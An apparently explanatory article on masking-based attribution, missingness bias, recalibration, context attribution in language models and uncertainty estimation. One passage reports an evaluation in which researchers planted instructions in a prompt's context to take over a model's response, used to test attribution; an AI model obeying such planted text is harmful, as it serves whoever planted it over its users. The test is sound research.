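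| Chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.0267 | 0.150 | 0.0088 |
| Breast tissue | 0.187 | 0.0219 | 0.154 | 0.0043 |
| MedQA | 0.161 | 0.170 | 0.0268 | 0.0009 |
| MedMCQA | 0.189 | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.0090 |
| PhysioNet (table) | 0.117 | 0.0056 | 0.0814 | 0.0050 |
| Breast cancer (table) | 0.102 | 0.0057 | 0.213 | 0.00002 |
| Cardiotocography (table) | 0.106 | 0.0066 | 0.285 | 0.0034 |

MCal had the lowest bias on seven of the eight datasets. Retraining did better on the brain scans, where its bias was about eleven times lower. For the language model, retraining barely reduced the bias on one set of questions and slightly increased it on the other.

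Surprisingly, a simple map could beat retraining, even though retraining can change everything about a model. Sridhar and colleagues suspect this is because MCal had a separate map for each masking rate, whereas one retrained model had to handle all rates. When they used a single map for all rates, it usually did worse than retraining. Retraining also beat MCal in some cases after longer training on the tables. The results therefore favour MCal more clearly on speed than on quality. Fitting a map took at most five seconds in their tests of different fitting-set sizes.

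The built-in methods did worse than the experiments by Jain and colleagues would suggest. Blocking attention to missing patches reduced the bias only slightly on two of the image datasets and increased it on the brain scans. It is unclear whether the medical images, the fine-tuning or the modification to the transformer caused these results, so developers should measure the bias in their own model.

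Temperature scaling left the measure at 0.102 for the breast-cancer table and moved it from 0.170 to 0.165 for the chest X-rays. In theory, it should not change the measure at all, because the measure counts only predicted classes and a temperature never changes these. The small difference for the X-rays may come from random masks. ReCalX would not improve the measure either, because it also leaves the predicted classes unchanged. It could still be used to reduce overconfidence, which the measure does not capture.

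There is less evidence about the attributions themselves. On the brain scans, LIME and SHAP scored better after calibration in a test of sufficiency, which keeps only the top-ranked features and measures how far the model's confidence falls. But MCal adjusts predictions on masked copies to match the clean prediction, so it may keep confidence high whichever features are visible. The smaller drop could therefore reflect the calibration as much as a better ranking. In one exam question for GPT-4o-mini, calibration increased the score of "hematuria" (blood in the urine), a typical sign of poisoning by the drug in one of the answer options. Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that medical experts would need to check such changes.

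The MCal paper tests the method only on medical datasets. Each map would need about a million parameters for ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 2.5 billion for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The paper suggests either penalizing large parameters or adjusting each class separately. Adjusting each class separately would need only 2,000 parameters for ImageNet, but it could not make corrections that depend on several classes at once. Both MCal and ReCalX need the model's logits, which some companies do not provide.

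### Is it still the same model?

Balasubramanian and Feizi object that a retrained model is only a surrogate for the original. Someone who wants to know why a hospital's classifier made a prediction learns little from studying a different classifier, even if both make the same prediction. The objection no longer applies if the hospital deploys the retrained model, because the attribution then describes the model in use. The remaining question is whether mask training has reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary scans.

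Layer masking and patch dropping do not change the model's output for an intact image, because the weights and the calculation stay the same when nothing is missing. ReCalX can change the stated confidence but never the predicted class. MCal is designed to change the predicted class of some masked copies. It could also change the prediction for an unmasked input, although Sridhar and colleagues report that it did not harm accuracy with or without masking on the three datasets they show.

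All four approaches deliberately change the model's behaviour on masked copies. This matters little to someone who wants to know what the model treats as evidence, but a developer who expects faulty cameras should use the original outputs.

After recalibration, the scores still depend on the model's arbitrary behaviour. In the two-column table, suppose we hide one column of each row and multiply the output by the number that brings it closest to the clean value in squared error. For $f$, the best multiplier is 1, and the occlusion scores for the row (1, 1) remain 1 and 0. For $g$, it is 1/221, and the scores change from 11 and −10 to 1.05 and 0.95. The scores for $g$ are no longer absurd, but they still differ from those for $f$. Both columns now look essential to $g$, although either one is enough to work out the other. The correction uses only the output, and we cannot tell from outputs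 of −10 and 11 that the row still contained all the information.

### When the evidence really is gone

A more serious worry about MCal is that its target for a masked copy is still "tumour" even when the mask hides the whole tumour. The model should become less confident of a tumour in that case, so the correction might conceal the loss of evidence that occlusion is supposed to measure.

This happens less than one might expect when there is enough fitting data. The map receives only the logits, so it gives the same output for all copies with the same logits. Suppose 1,000 copies have nearly the same logits, and the model called 600 of the originals "tumour" and 400 "healthy". The loss is lowest when the corrected probability of a tumour is 60%. If the visible patches contain no evidence, the best output is the overall share of tumour predictions. If that share is 50%, hiding the tumour would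 still reduce the probability from nearly 100% to about 50%, so the tumour would get a high score.

Retraining can conceal more of the information lost through masking than recalibration can, because a retrained network can learn to use clues in the remaining pixels that the original model ignored, such as swelling elsewhere in the brain. Hiding the tumour then barely changes the output. The retrained network may diagnose well, but its results make the tumour look less important than it was for the original prediction.

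The reasoning about MCal also fails when the fitting set is small. A map with more parameters than examples can learn to return "tumour" for the copies made from scans with a tumour, even when no evidence of it is visible. When Sridhar and colleagues used small fitting sets, the loss kept falling but accuracy on new data improved little. The risk is greatest for rare diseases, because a fitting set may contain only a handful of cases. To check for this, a developer can set aside some scans with known tumours, cover each tumour completely and see whether the corrected probability falls.

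## Masking text and images in large language models

The medical exam questions in the MCal tests had fixed answer options, so the language model worked much like a classifier. When a model writes its own answer, the user has to decide which number to track and which parts of the prompt should get scores. The software also needs a way to remove words without turning the rest into nonsense.

### Which output, which features

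The usual approach is to let the model write an answer once and keep that answer fixed. For each masked copy of the prompt, the software then computes the probability that the model would have written the same answer. If the answer consists of the tokens $r_1, \dots, r_T$ and the prompt is $x$, this is

$$\ln p(r \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(r_t \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1}).$$

The model does not have to write anything new, so each masked copy takes only one run.

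The summed log-probability of an answer does not show which tokens became less likely. Suppose an answer has 40 tokens, including the word "blue", and each has a probability of 0.9. If removing a sentence from the prompt lowers only the probability of "blue", to 0.09, the sum falls by 2.3. It also falls by 2.3 if every token drops from 0.9 to 0.85, which could reflect a slight change in style. Tracking only the token "blue" separates these cases, but someone has to pick the token.

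A fixed answer also loses probability when the model would say the same thing in different words. Another approach is to sample new answers and count how many agree. If 18 of 20 answers say "blue" with the full prompt and only 6 of 20 do without one sentence, that sentence scores 0.6, with a standard error of about 0.12. This works for models that return only text, but it takes 20 generations per copy of the prompt and a rule for deciding which answers agree. *Automated Detection of Pre-training Text in Black-box LLMs* (2025) uses GILOT, which compares the whole distribution of generated texts with and without a token.

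*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) mostly scores sentences, but it can also score words, paragraphs or whole documents. It can explain a single statement in the answer by holding the text before it fixed, but this can hide a source when the answer repeats itself. For example, if an answer first says that a coating turns blue and later explains what the blue colour means, the later "blue" follows from the earlier one. Deleting the original source then has little effect on the later statement, even though that statement would not exist without the source.

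In models that also accept images, a feature can be a patch of the image or the whole image. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) masks images by changing their pixels and encodes each masked copy again. It replaces words of the question with padding tokens and leaves the generated text unchanged. Re-encoding matters because image encoders usually mix information between patches, so a patch removed after encoding could leave traces in its neighbours.

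### Four ways to remove text

Software can delete text, replace it with a placeholder, hide it from attention or have a model rewrite the prompt without it.

| Method | Positions and length | Grammar | Familiarity to the model | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | later words move up, and the prompt gets shorter | often breaks without a word, usually survives without a sentence | good if most sentences remain | answer probabilities |
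| Placeholder | unchanged with one placeholder per token | has visible gaps | depends on the training text | answer probabilities |
| Hide from attention | positions unchanged, but fewer visible tokens | as with deletion | as with deletion, except for gaps in the position numbers | the model's internals |
| Rewrite | both can change | stays intact | usually good | answer probabilities and a second model |

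With sampled answers in place of probabilities, every method except hiding also works on a model that returns only text.

Language models often have difficulty detecting deleted text. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 language models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers missing, and asked what was missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.6% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed items and wrongly named ones. Marking each gap with a placeholder improved performance by 35.7% on average. Newer models may do better, but the difference suggests that placeholders help models detect that something is missing. This is a disadvantage when placeholders are used for attribution, because the sign that something is missing can also affect the output.

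Researchers disagree about how much harm placeholders do. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces "green" in "He is a green hand" with a mask token, and argues that this introduces no out-of-distribution artefacts. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) write that masking makes generative models produce degenerate outputs. BERT's training included its placeholder, but many generative models learn only to predict the next token and may never have been trained on one. Sridhar and colleagues measured missingness bias in Llama-3.1-8B with a placeholder, which is also evidence against the claim that there are no artefacts.

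The choice of filler does not always affect comparisons of attribution methods. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) repeated a removal test with padding tokens instead of vectors of zeros, and its methods kept their ranking against older ones on the LLaMA and Qwen models. The paper did not use start-of-text or end-of-text tokens as filler, because these can attract a lot of attention regardless of the text's content.

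*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) hides tokens from attention because deletion would shift the positions of later words and require splitting the text into tokens again. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, work out exactly what hiding does. At position $t$, an attention head outputs the weighted average

$$o_t = \frac{\sum_{j \le t} \chi_j\, e^{a_{tj}}\, u_j}{\sum_{j \le t} \chi_j\, e^{a_{tj}}},$$

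where $u_j$ is the information from token $j$, $a_{tj}$ is the strength of its match with position $t$, and $\chi_j$ is 1 if the token is visible and 0 if it is hidden. A hidden token drops out of both sums. The model's other operations handle each position separately. Hiding a token in every layer therefore gives the same result as deleting it and leaving the position numbers of the other tokens unchanged.

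Hiding a word only in later layers is not enough to remove its influence, because the words after it have already absorbed some of its content. *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness* (2026) addresses this problem in a system based on BERT, where masking the encoded text can leave traces of the deleted words in the remaining positions. The paper checks its results by deleting the characters themselves and encoding the text again.

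Rewriting keeps the text natural, but the user has to decide what the new version should say. Sarpong and Commey mention a paraphrase as one possible reference. A good paraphrase keeps the meaning, so comparing it with the original measures the effect of the wording, not the information. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes ReAgent, a method that replaces one token at a time with plausible alternatives. If "red" replaces "blue", the score partly measures the effect of adding a false statement rather than removing a true one. A rewriting model can also restore the missing fact from the rest of the prompt, as LaMa did with the rose hips.

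### Tests with more than one removal method

Basu and Chakraborty compared two ways of removing text on the same seven generative models, which had at most 8 billion parameters. They kept the 20% of tokens with the highest attention or gradient scores and either deleted the other tokens or replaced them with words from other texts. They then counted how often the selected tokens preserved the prediction better than a random set of the same size. An attribution no better than chance would beat the random set about half the time.

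For Llama-3.2 on the task of judging how two sentences relate, attention scores won 86.4% of the time with deletion but only 42.6% with replacement. Gradient scores won 83.7% and 83.4%, respectively, so a test with deletion alone would have put attention slightly ahead and missed that it was far behind with replacement. For a Qwen model on the same task, attention scores won about 77% with either method. In five of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, switching the removal method moved the result for attention across the paper's 55% threshold for positive evidence.

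These were classification tasks, so the result may not apply to long generated answers. The replacement method was also crude. In one example, it turned "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" into "gorgeous a seductive an", which is hardly more natural than "gorgeous seductive", the text left after deletion.

Large language models might tolerate masking because their training text is full of fragments, such as headlines, lists, forum posts and pages that break off in the middle. The median gap between deletion and replacement on short texts, only 1.7 percentage points, fits this explanation. But the gap of 44 points for Llama-3.2 is hard to reconcile with it, and there was also a large gap on longer texts. On film reviews, attention scores for the same model won 71.3% of the time with deletion and 91.8% with replacement. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review leaves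 badly degraded text.

A model that has read many fragments may also have learned what usually accompanies them, such as careless writing, and this can bias its output. ResNet-50 mistook black squares for a crossword because it had seen real crosswords. The argument is fairly convincing for a prompt that has lost a few whole sentences, but weak for one that has lost most of its words.

### Context attribution

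Context attribution scores the parts of a prompt, such as search results or an attached report, by their effect on the answer. ContextCite does this as follows:

1. Let the model answer with the full prompt, and keep the answer.
2. Split the context into $d$ sentences, and delete each with probability one half.
3. Run the model on the shortened prompt to get the probability $p$ of the original answer.
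4. Convert $p$ to log-odds, $y$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for $n$ random selections, and fit a sparse linear model to the results.

If $z_{ki}$ is 1 when sentence $i$ was present in run $k$ and 0 otherwise, the fit minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big(y_k - b - \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i z_{ki}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i|.$$

The coefficient $w_i$ is the score of sentence $i$. The method is close to LIME, except that it weights every copy equally, however much text is missing.

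In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32 runs for a context of 98 sentences. An ordinary linear fit would have no unique solution, because there are more unknowns than measurements. The penalty $\lambda$ makes the problem manageable by pushing most scores to exactly zero. This is reasonable only if few sentences matter. The researchers found that, even in long contexts, there were often only a few sentences whose deletion changed the probability of a statement by a factor of two or more.

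For a prompt with 200 sentences, leaving out one sentence at a time takes 200 runs, plus one for the full prompt. ContextCite with 32 runs uses prompts that are half as long on average, so it processes about 3,200 sentences, compared with 39,800 for the 200 runs that leave one out. Even with 256 runs, the highest number tested, ContextCite processes less text than leaving out one sentence at a time.

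ContextCite matched or outperformed leave-one-out, attention, gradients and text similarity on three datasets with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, even with 32 runs. The tests measured how well the scores predicted the effect of deleting sentences, so any distortion that deletion causes affects both the scores and the tests. A separate experiment is more convincing because the researchers knew what caused the answer. They planted instructions in the context to take over the model's response, and ContextCite gave the planted text the top score more than 95% of the time. However, a single passage that dictates the answer is an easy case for a sparse linear model.

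ContextCite can give credit to a fact stated in two places because some of its masked copies of the context lack both sentences. Leaving out one sentence at a time can't do this. However, ContextCite relies on how the model responds to prompts with half their context missing.

### Cheaper estimates

*AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up leave-one-out by reusing stored computations, scoring larger units before smaller ones, and using a smaller model in place of the original. Computations for the text before a removed sentence can be reused because a language model processes text from left to right. If the 200 sentences form 20 equal paragraphs, scoring the paragraphs and then the sentences in the two highest-scoring paragraphs takes 40 runs. But the first stage may miss a fact that occurs in two paragraphs, and the smaller model may not rely on the same sentences as the original.

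Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, avoid removing text from each new prompt. Their method, AT2, computes the score of a sentence as

$$\phi_i = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h} A_{\ell h}(i),$$

where $A_{\ell h}(i)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ pays to sentence $i$ while the model writes the answer. The coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$ show how much to rely on each head. AT2 learns them once, by removing random parts of many training prompts and fitting the effects. They report that it performs on par with methods that remove text for every prompt, at a fraction of the cost. It can also score the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. Since the coefficients come from example prompts, they may work less well on prompts that are very different.

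Plain attention scores take less computation but are less consistent. In ContextCite's tests, they came close to ContextCite's own results on Llama-3-8B but did quite poorly on Phi-3-mini. *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces answers back through conversations with several turns, needed 64 runs for each ContextCite attribution and one for attention. Despite the extra runs, ContextCite traced the links between turns better than attention with only two of the four models on TauBench, a set of conversations in which a model uses tools, and by small margins (55.3 against 52.3 and 54.0 against 50.0).

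Liaw and colleagues estimate the effect of leaving out each part of the prompt, using a number of runs that does not grow with the prompt's length. They fade each token gradually by allowing $\chi_j$ to take values between 0 and 1, and study how the log-probability of the answer changes near the full prompt. One gradient computation gives the first-order effect of fading every token. They then use random combinations of tokens to estimate the higher-order terms needed to predict the effect of complete removal. For an error proportional to $\varepsilon$, the method needs on the order of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ runs, and they prove that no method with the same kind of access can do substantially better.

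The guarantee assumes that the higher-order terms shrink quickly enough. The experiment that tested this used one prompt with 12 passages and a model with about a billion parameters. The terms did shrink over the four orders measured, but the passage with the answer had to be handled separately and exactly. Each run also takes more compute than an ordinary one because it computes higher derivatives. Liaw and colleagues call their experiments "extremely minimal" and note that leaving out each of the 12 passages in turn might be faster.

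### Text that repeats what the model knows

A sentence can support an answer and still get an attribution score near zero because the model learned the same fact in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a documentation page that correctly says a command works in an older version of a programming library. If the model learned this in training, deleting the page does not change the answer. The score therefore depends on the training data as well as the prompt, and text on common subjects can look less important than text on rare ones.

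To test this, they compared each method's rankings before and after a model learned the relevant material through fine-tuning. For Llama 3 8B, the agreement, where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.42 for ContextCite, 0.43 for TokenShapley, and 0.36 for both AttriBoT and a method called TracLLM. Fine-tuning can change a model in other ways, so new knowledge may not explain all the disagreement.

Trinh and colleagues call such scores unfaithful, since the sentence supports the answer in both cases. But Cohen-Wang and colleagues designed ContextCite to find what caused a statement, so it is meant to give the context no credit if the model relied on its training. A low score is therefore correct for a developer who wants to know whether the model used the page, but it would mislead a reader looking for a citation to check the answer. The score also cannot distinguish an irrelevant page from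 one that repeats what the model learned in training.

### When a whole image or text is missing

An alternative to masking is to ask the model which inputs it needs. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, tested this on ten models that accept images and text, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They gave a model a film's plot summary without its poster and asked for the genres. They also asked what it would answer if it had the poster, and whether the summary was enough. Then they supplied both and compared the new answer with the old one. They repeated this starting with only the poster. They left the withheld input out completely, so no blank picture could confuse the model.

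The table shows how often the models predicted that the answer would change and how often it did. Each figure is the median over 20 combinations of model and missing input.

| Task | Inputs | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres | summary and poster | 9.6% | 70.1% |
| Symmetry of a function (even, odd or neither) | text and image with the same information | 0% | 7.4% |
| Maximum flow in a network | text and image with the same information | 0% | 34.4% |
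| Questions about driving scenes | two sets of three camera views | 1.8% | 28.7% |

Actual changes exceeded predicted ones in 78 of the 80 combinations. In the other two, no answers changed. For the function and network tasks, either form contains everything needed, so predicting no change is reasonable in principle. The answers still changed, probably because the models could not read both forms equally well.

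Model warnings that the summary or poster alone was not enough were usually correct, since adding the other input changed the answer in a median of 77.6% of those cases. But these warnings covered a median of only 13.9% of the answers that changed. The models' responses were also inaccurate about inputs already provided. With both the summary and poster available, the responses stated in 14.3% of cases that neither alone would have led to the same answer, but separate runs on each input showed that this was true in 38.0% of cases.

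The wording of the questions explains part of the gap. The prompt included a hint that repeating the current answer was fine if the missing input would add nothing. Removing this hint for two models raised the median predicted change for films from 10.3% to 32.0%, still well below the actual rate. Counting only larger differences between sets of genres reduced the actual rate from 70.1% to 62.9%. Asking for an explanation also changed some answers by itself, but the gap remained when both answers used the same prompt format. The researchers ran every model without extended reasoning in the main tests. When they repeated the tests with it for two small models, the gap was almost unchanged.

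The models' explanations did better on the driving questions, for which people had marked which camera view contained the evidence. When a model named a single set of views as sufficient, it chose the one with the evidence in 97.3% of cases. Comparing the model's answers when it was given each set alone identified the right set in 86.9% of the cases where that method pointed to a single set. There were only 55 questions, but the result suggests that a model may be able to point to the relevant evidence even when it cannot predict how its answer would change without that evidence.

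## Estimating a model's uncertainty where data are sparse

The models that answered questions about films could output a warning that the missing poster mattered, although they rarely did. An ordinary classifier outputs only probabilities, which can be close to 1 for inputs unlike anything in its training data.

### Confidence far from the data

Suppose a classifier was trained on inputs $x$ between −1 and 1, and the difference between its two logits is $3x$. At $x = 1$, the edge of the training data, it gives the more likely class a probability of 95%. At $x = 10$, where it had no training examples, it gives the other class a probability of about one in ten trillion.

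Many image classifiers can also be overconfident on inputs far from their training data. They consist of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Far enough out in any direction, such a network is linear, so the gap between its logits usually keeps growing, and its confidence grows too. Pixel values are bounded, which rules out the most extreme cases. But ordinary training only moves examples to the correct side of a decision boundary and does nothing to lower confidence in areas without training data.

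Text classifiers also make confident mistakes on unusual inputs. The HANS test set, for classifiers that judge whether one sentence implies another, targets shortcuts such as assuming an implication because the sentences share most of their words. In *UAT-LITE*, Hossain, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) identify overconfident errors on pairs without an implication as the main failure on HANS. Temperature scaling reliably reduced calibration error on HANS and three other shifted test sets, but it was not always best for deciding which answers to withhold. With two classes, applying a single temperature does not change how inputs rank by confidence, so a confident mistake on an unusual sentence still ranks above a less confident correct answer.

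### Recognising a sparse region

If a training set is published, researchers can search it for examples near an input. Many developers of large language models do not disclose their training text, so outsiders have to rely on indirect signs of where data are sparse.

One way to estimate whether a prompt resembles a model's training data is to compare internal representations, the lists of numbers that a network computes on the way to its output. An analyst can measure the distance between the prompt's representation and those of reference texts, such as Wikipedia articles. But the hidden training corpus may cover other subjects, so a prompt can be far from the reference texts and still resemble the training data. A strange prompt may also be close to the reference texts, because a network discards details that did not help during training.

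A simple way to estimate where training data are sparse is to count how often a name or word occurs in public text. A low count is a reasonable warning of sparse data, but a high count can mislead. A question about a meeting between two famous people contains only common names, even if no text describes the meeting. A high count may also combine several people who share a name.

Perplexity can be computed without outside text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a model that gives every token a probability of 0.25 has a perplexity of 4. A spelling mistake can raise the perplexity of an easy question, and predictable words can keep perplexity low even when a sentence contains a doubtful fact. For example, if 19 tokens of a sentence each have a probability of 0.9 and the twentieth, a birth year, has a probability of 0.05, the perplexity is 1.28. A sentence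 in which every token has a probability of 0.75 has a higher perplexity, 1.33.

### Ensembles and their substitutes

An ensemble consists of several models trained separately on the same data, usually from different random starting weights. The models should agree where data are plentiful and may differ where data are sparse. Gillis and Trappenberg consider ensembles of full networks the gold standard because separately trained networks can reach quite different solutions.

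However, Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that the size of the disagreement can depend on the training procedure. In the two-column table, for example, training leaves the difference between the two weights at its random starting value. The output for the masked row (1, 0) is the first weight. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of $\alpha$, the outputs for this row have a standard deviation of $\alpha/\sqrt{2}$. That is 0.71 for $\alpha = 1$ and 0.007 for $\alpha = 0.01$, although both ensembles fit the training rows perfectly. The disagreement distinguishes the masked row from the original row (1, 1), on which all members agree, but its size is a poor guide to how wrong the output for the masked row might be.

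Ensemble members can also agree when epistemic uncertainty is high. Some models learn from many small datasets to predict the correct probability given limited evidence. If that probability is 50%, every well-trained member returns 50%, so their disagreement is zero even when one more observation would determine the answer. In Young's experiments, the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty fell by three orders of magnitude while the true value stayed the same.

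Dropout sampling needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off random units during training. If it is left on afterwards, the output varies from run to run, and this variation serves as the uncertainty estimate. Hossain and colleagues apply the method to BERT-family classifiers, with three to ten runs per text and dropout rates between 0.1 and 0.3. The user sets these rates, so the variation does not automatically reflect a lack of data. At a rate of 0.1, dropout changes a number $z$ inside the network to either 0 or $z/0.9$. The standard deviation is then $|z|/3$, whether the word occurred twice in training or two million times. Later layers may turn this noise into a more useful signal, but they are not guaranteed to do so.

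UAT-LITE also uses the variation inside the network. By default, a token whose representation varies a lot spreads its attention more evenly over the other tokens. On texts from genres not in the training data, UAT-LITE with temperature scaling had about the same average calibration error as temperature scaling alone. Hossain and colleagues found the combination most reliable on the four test sets that differed more from the training data.

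Distance-based estimators run the network once on an input and measure how far the resulting internal features are from those of the training examples. Gillis and Trappenberg rate several of them as computationally light and among the best at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. A developer who fine-tunes a language model can measure distances to the fine-tuning examples even if the original corpus is secret. However, a prompt far from those examples may still resemble text in the original corpus.

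Bayesian methods replace the single set of trained weights with a probability distribution over weights that fit the data. The Laplace approximation, for example, puts a normal distribution around the trained weights, with more spread in directions that barely affect the training loss. In the classifier with logit difference $3x$, suppose the slope has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Averaging over possible slopes limits the confidence to about 98% however large $x$ becomes, because that is the probability that the slope is positive. This limit prevents the near-certainty that a fixed slope of 3 would give at large $x$, but it is still far above 50%.

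For large language models, a common shortcut is to apply the distribution only to the small set of weights added during fine-tuning. This treats everything the model learned earlier as certain, which is a serious limitation if the original corpus barely covered the subject. Approximation adds further error. Gillis and Trappenberg report that Bayesian approximations that take little compute often differ substantially from the results of sampling, which takes much more.

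### Splitting total entropy

If $M$ models give class probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$ for an input, and their average is $\bar p$, the total entropy splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + I, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c.$$

The first part is the expected entropy, which researchers usually interpret as aleatoric uncertainty. The second part, $I$, is the mutual information between the prediction and the choice of model, and is the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty. $I$ is zero when all the models give the same probabilities. The table shows both parts, in nats, for two models and two classes.

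| Predictions | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 and 10/90 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 50/50 and 50/50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 90/10 and 90/10 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |

The first row does not quite add up because of rounding. The first two rows have the same average prediction, 50/50, and differ only in how the entropy splits.

Entropy is one of several possible measures. For the models in the first row, the variance of the label splits into $0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16$, where the second term is epistemic. The epistemic share is therefore 64%, compared with 53% for entropy. *JUCAL* (2026), which calibrates the two kinds of uncertainty jointly, acknowledges that formal definitions give different amounts of each. Other classifiers return a range of probabilities for each class and use its width to measure epistemic uncertainty.

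### Do the two kinds separate?

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers use the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many quantities. "Aleatoric" can refer to noise in the training data, noise in the test data, the expected entropy of the current model or the entropy that would remain after unlimited data. These can all differ. They also argue that mutual information is only an estimate of how much uncertainty more data would remove, and can be very inaccurate when data are sparse.

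If a coin's bias is unknown and every bias is equally likely, the total entropy of the next toss is 0.69, the expected entropy is 0.50 and the mutual information is 0.19. Unlimited tosses would reduce the entropy by 0.69 if the coin has two heads, but not at all if it is fair. The mutual information estimates this reduction correctly on average over all possible coins, but it can be far off for a particular coin. In simulations with 1 to 1,000 observations, Bickford Smith and colleagues found that such errors shrink as data accumulate. Mutual information therefore estimates the effect of more data least accurately where data are sparse. Bickford Smith and colleagues still consider it useful for choosing which example to label next, because that choice depends more on short-run gains.

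*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adds that mutual information is not highest under complete ignorance. It is 0.19 for the coin of unknown bias and 0.37 for the two models that predict 90/10 and 10/90. The paper also cites a 2025 finding by Tomov and others that existing estimators become almost random when the data are noticeably ambiguous.

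Bickford Smith and colleagues want to replace the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic". They start with a decision and a loss function, and define uncertainty as the lowest expected loss that any choice can achieve under the model's predictions. The reducible part is the amount that loss is expected to fall after unlimited new data are collected in a specified way.

Other papers keep the distinction but qualify it. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) treats it as relative to the chosen model, as Gillis and Trappenberg do. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes doubts about whether the two kinds of uncertainty separate cleanly in large models, but still focuses on epistemic uncertainty.

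Young divides epistemic uncertainty further, into a part that more of the same data would reduce and a part that requires data from elsewhere. Suppose the labels in a rare region are equally likely to be 90% or 10% positive, and data from outside the region provide no information about which. The epistemic uncertainty is then 0.37 nats. If one training example in 10,000 comes from the region, Young's bound implies that at least a quarter of the uncertainty remains, on average, after 7,800 examples. Ten labels collected inside the region would reduce the average uncertainty below 0.01 nats. When the developer can identify the region, targeted collection is the better use of money.

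Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, defend the usual measures by deriving them from a single quantity. They score how implausible a model's predicted outcomes are in reality and average this over the models. With a logarithmic loss, the result is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p \,\|\, p^*) + I + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m),$$

where $p^*$ is the true distribution. The first term is the bias of the average prediction. Other losses lead to other published measures, including those based on variance, so disagreement between measures need not be a contradiction.

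If two models both predict 90/10 and the true distribution is 10/90, the mutual information is 0, the expected entropy is 0.33 and the bias is 1.76. Calculating the bias requires the true distribution, which is unavailable in practice. Alamri et al. treat bias as separate from uncertainty, whereas Jimenez et al. (2026) and Wizgall et al. (2026) count it as epistemic uncertainty and call current estimators incomplete. Either way, models with the same architecture and training data can extrapolate in the same wrong direction on rare inputs, so agreement between them is weak evidence that a prediction is right, although disagreement is a useful warning.

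### Semantic entropy for generated text

A language model can phrase the same answer in many ways, and entropy over whole texts counts each wording as a different answer. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and others described in *Nature* in 2024, avoids this:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
3. Calculate $-\sum_g q_g \ln q_g$, where $q_g$ is the share of answers in group $g$.

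Suppose ten answers about a battle are all worded differently, but seven give the year 1912, two give 1921 and one gives 1915. The entropy over wordings is 2.30, and the semantic entropy is 0.80. If all ten answers gave 1912, the semantic entropy would be zero.

The measure would also be zero if the date 1912 were wrong and the model had learned it from the only page about the battle. A high value can come from an ambiguous question as well as from missing knowledge, so the measure does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Small samples add error, since five answers have a 59% chance of missing an alternative that the model would give 10% of the time.

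In *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested how well uncertainty estimators identified wrong answers from three models on three datasets. Semantic entropy, computed from five answers per question, beat the perplexity of the answer in five of the nine combinations of model and dataset. For Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity was better on all three datasets. The models answered from documents in the prompt, so these results are weak evidence of how the estimators perform on rare facts that a model has to recall.

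### Avoiding a full ensemble

Bakman and colleagues propose an estimator that needs less computation and uses the model's internal activity. They define epistemic uncertainty as the divergence between the model's next-token probabilities and the true ones, and they approximate the true ones with the same model given the best possible prompt. The divergence is then at most a constant times the distance between the model's final internal states with and without that prompt. Because the best prompt is unknown, they approximate the distance with three features: reliance on the document, comprehension of it and honesty.

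To find the feature for reliance, the method runs the model on many examples, instructing it once to look at the context and once to use its own knowledge. The feature is the main direction of the difference between the internal states across these examples. The method finds the other two features in a similar way, then fits one weight per feature to predict whether an answer is correct. This takes 256 labelled answers. Using the estimator requires no new samples.

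Bakman and colleagues tested the estimator under a shift by fitting it on one dataset and applying it to another. It held up better than SAPLMA, a classifier that predicts correctness from internal states, but they did not include semantic entropy in this comparison. On a dataset of stories, the estimator did worse than semantic entropy, scoring 38.5 against 54.4. Bakman and colleagues attribute this to the length of the texts; 13.3% of the examples exceeded the 32,000 tokens that Mistral 7B can process.

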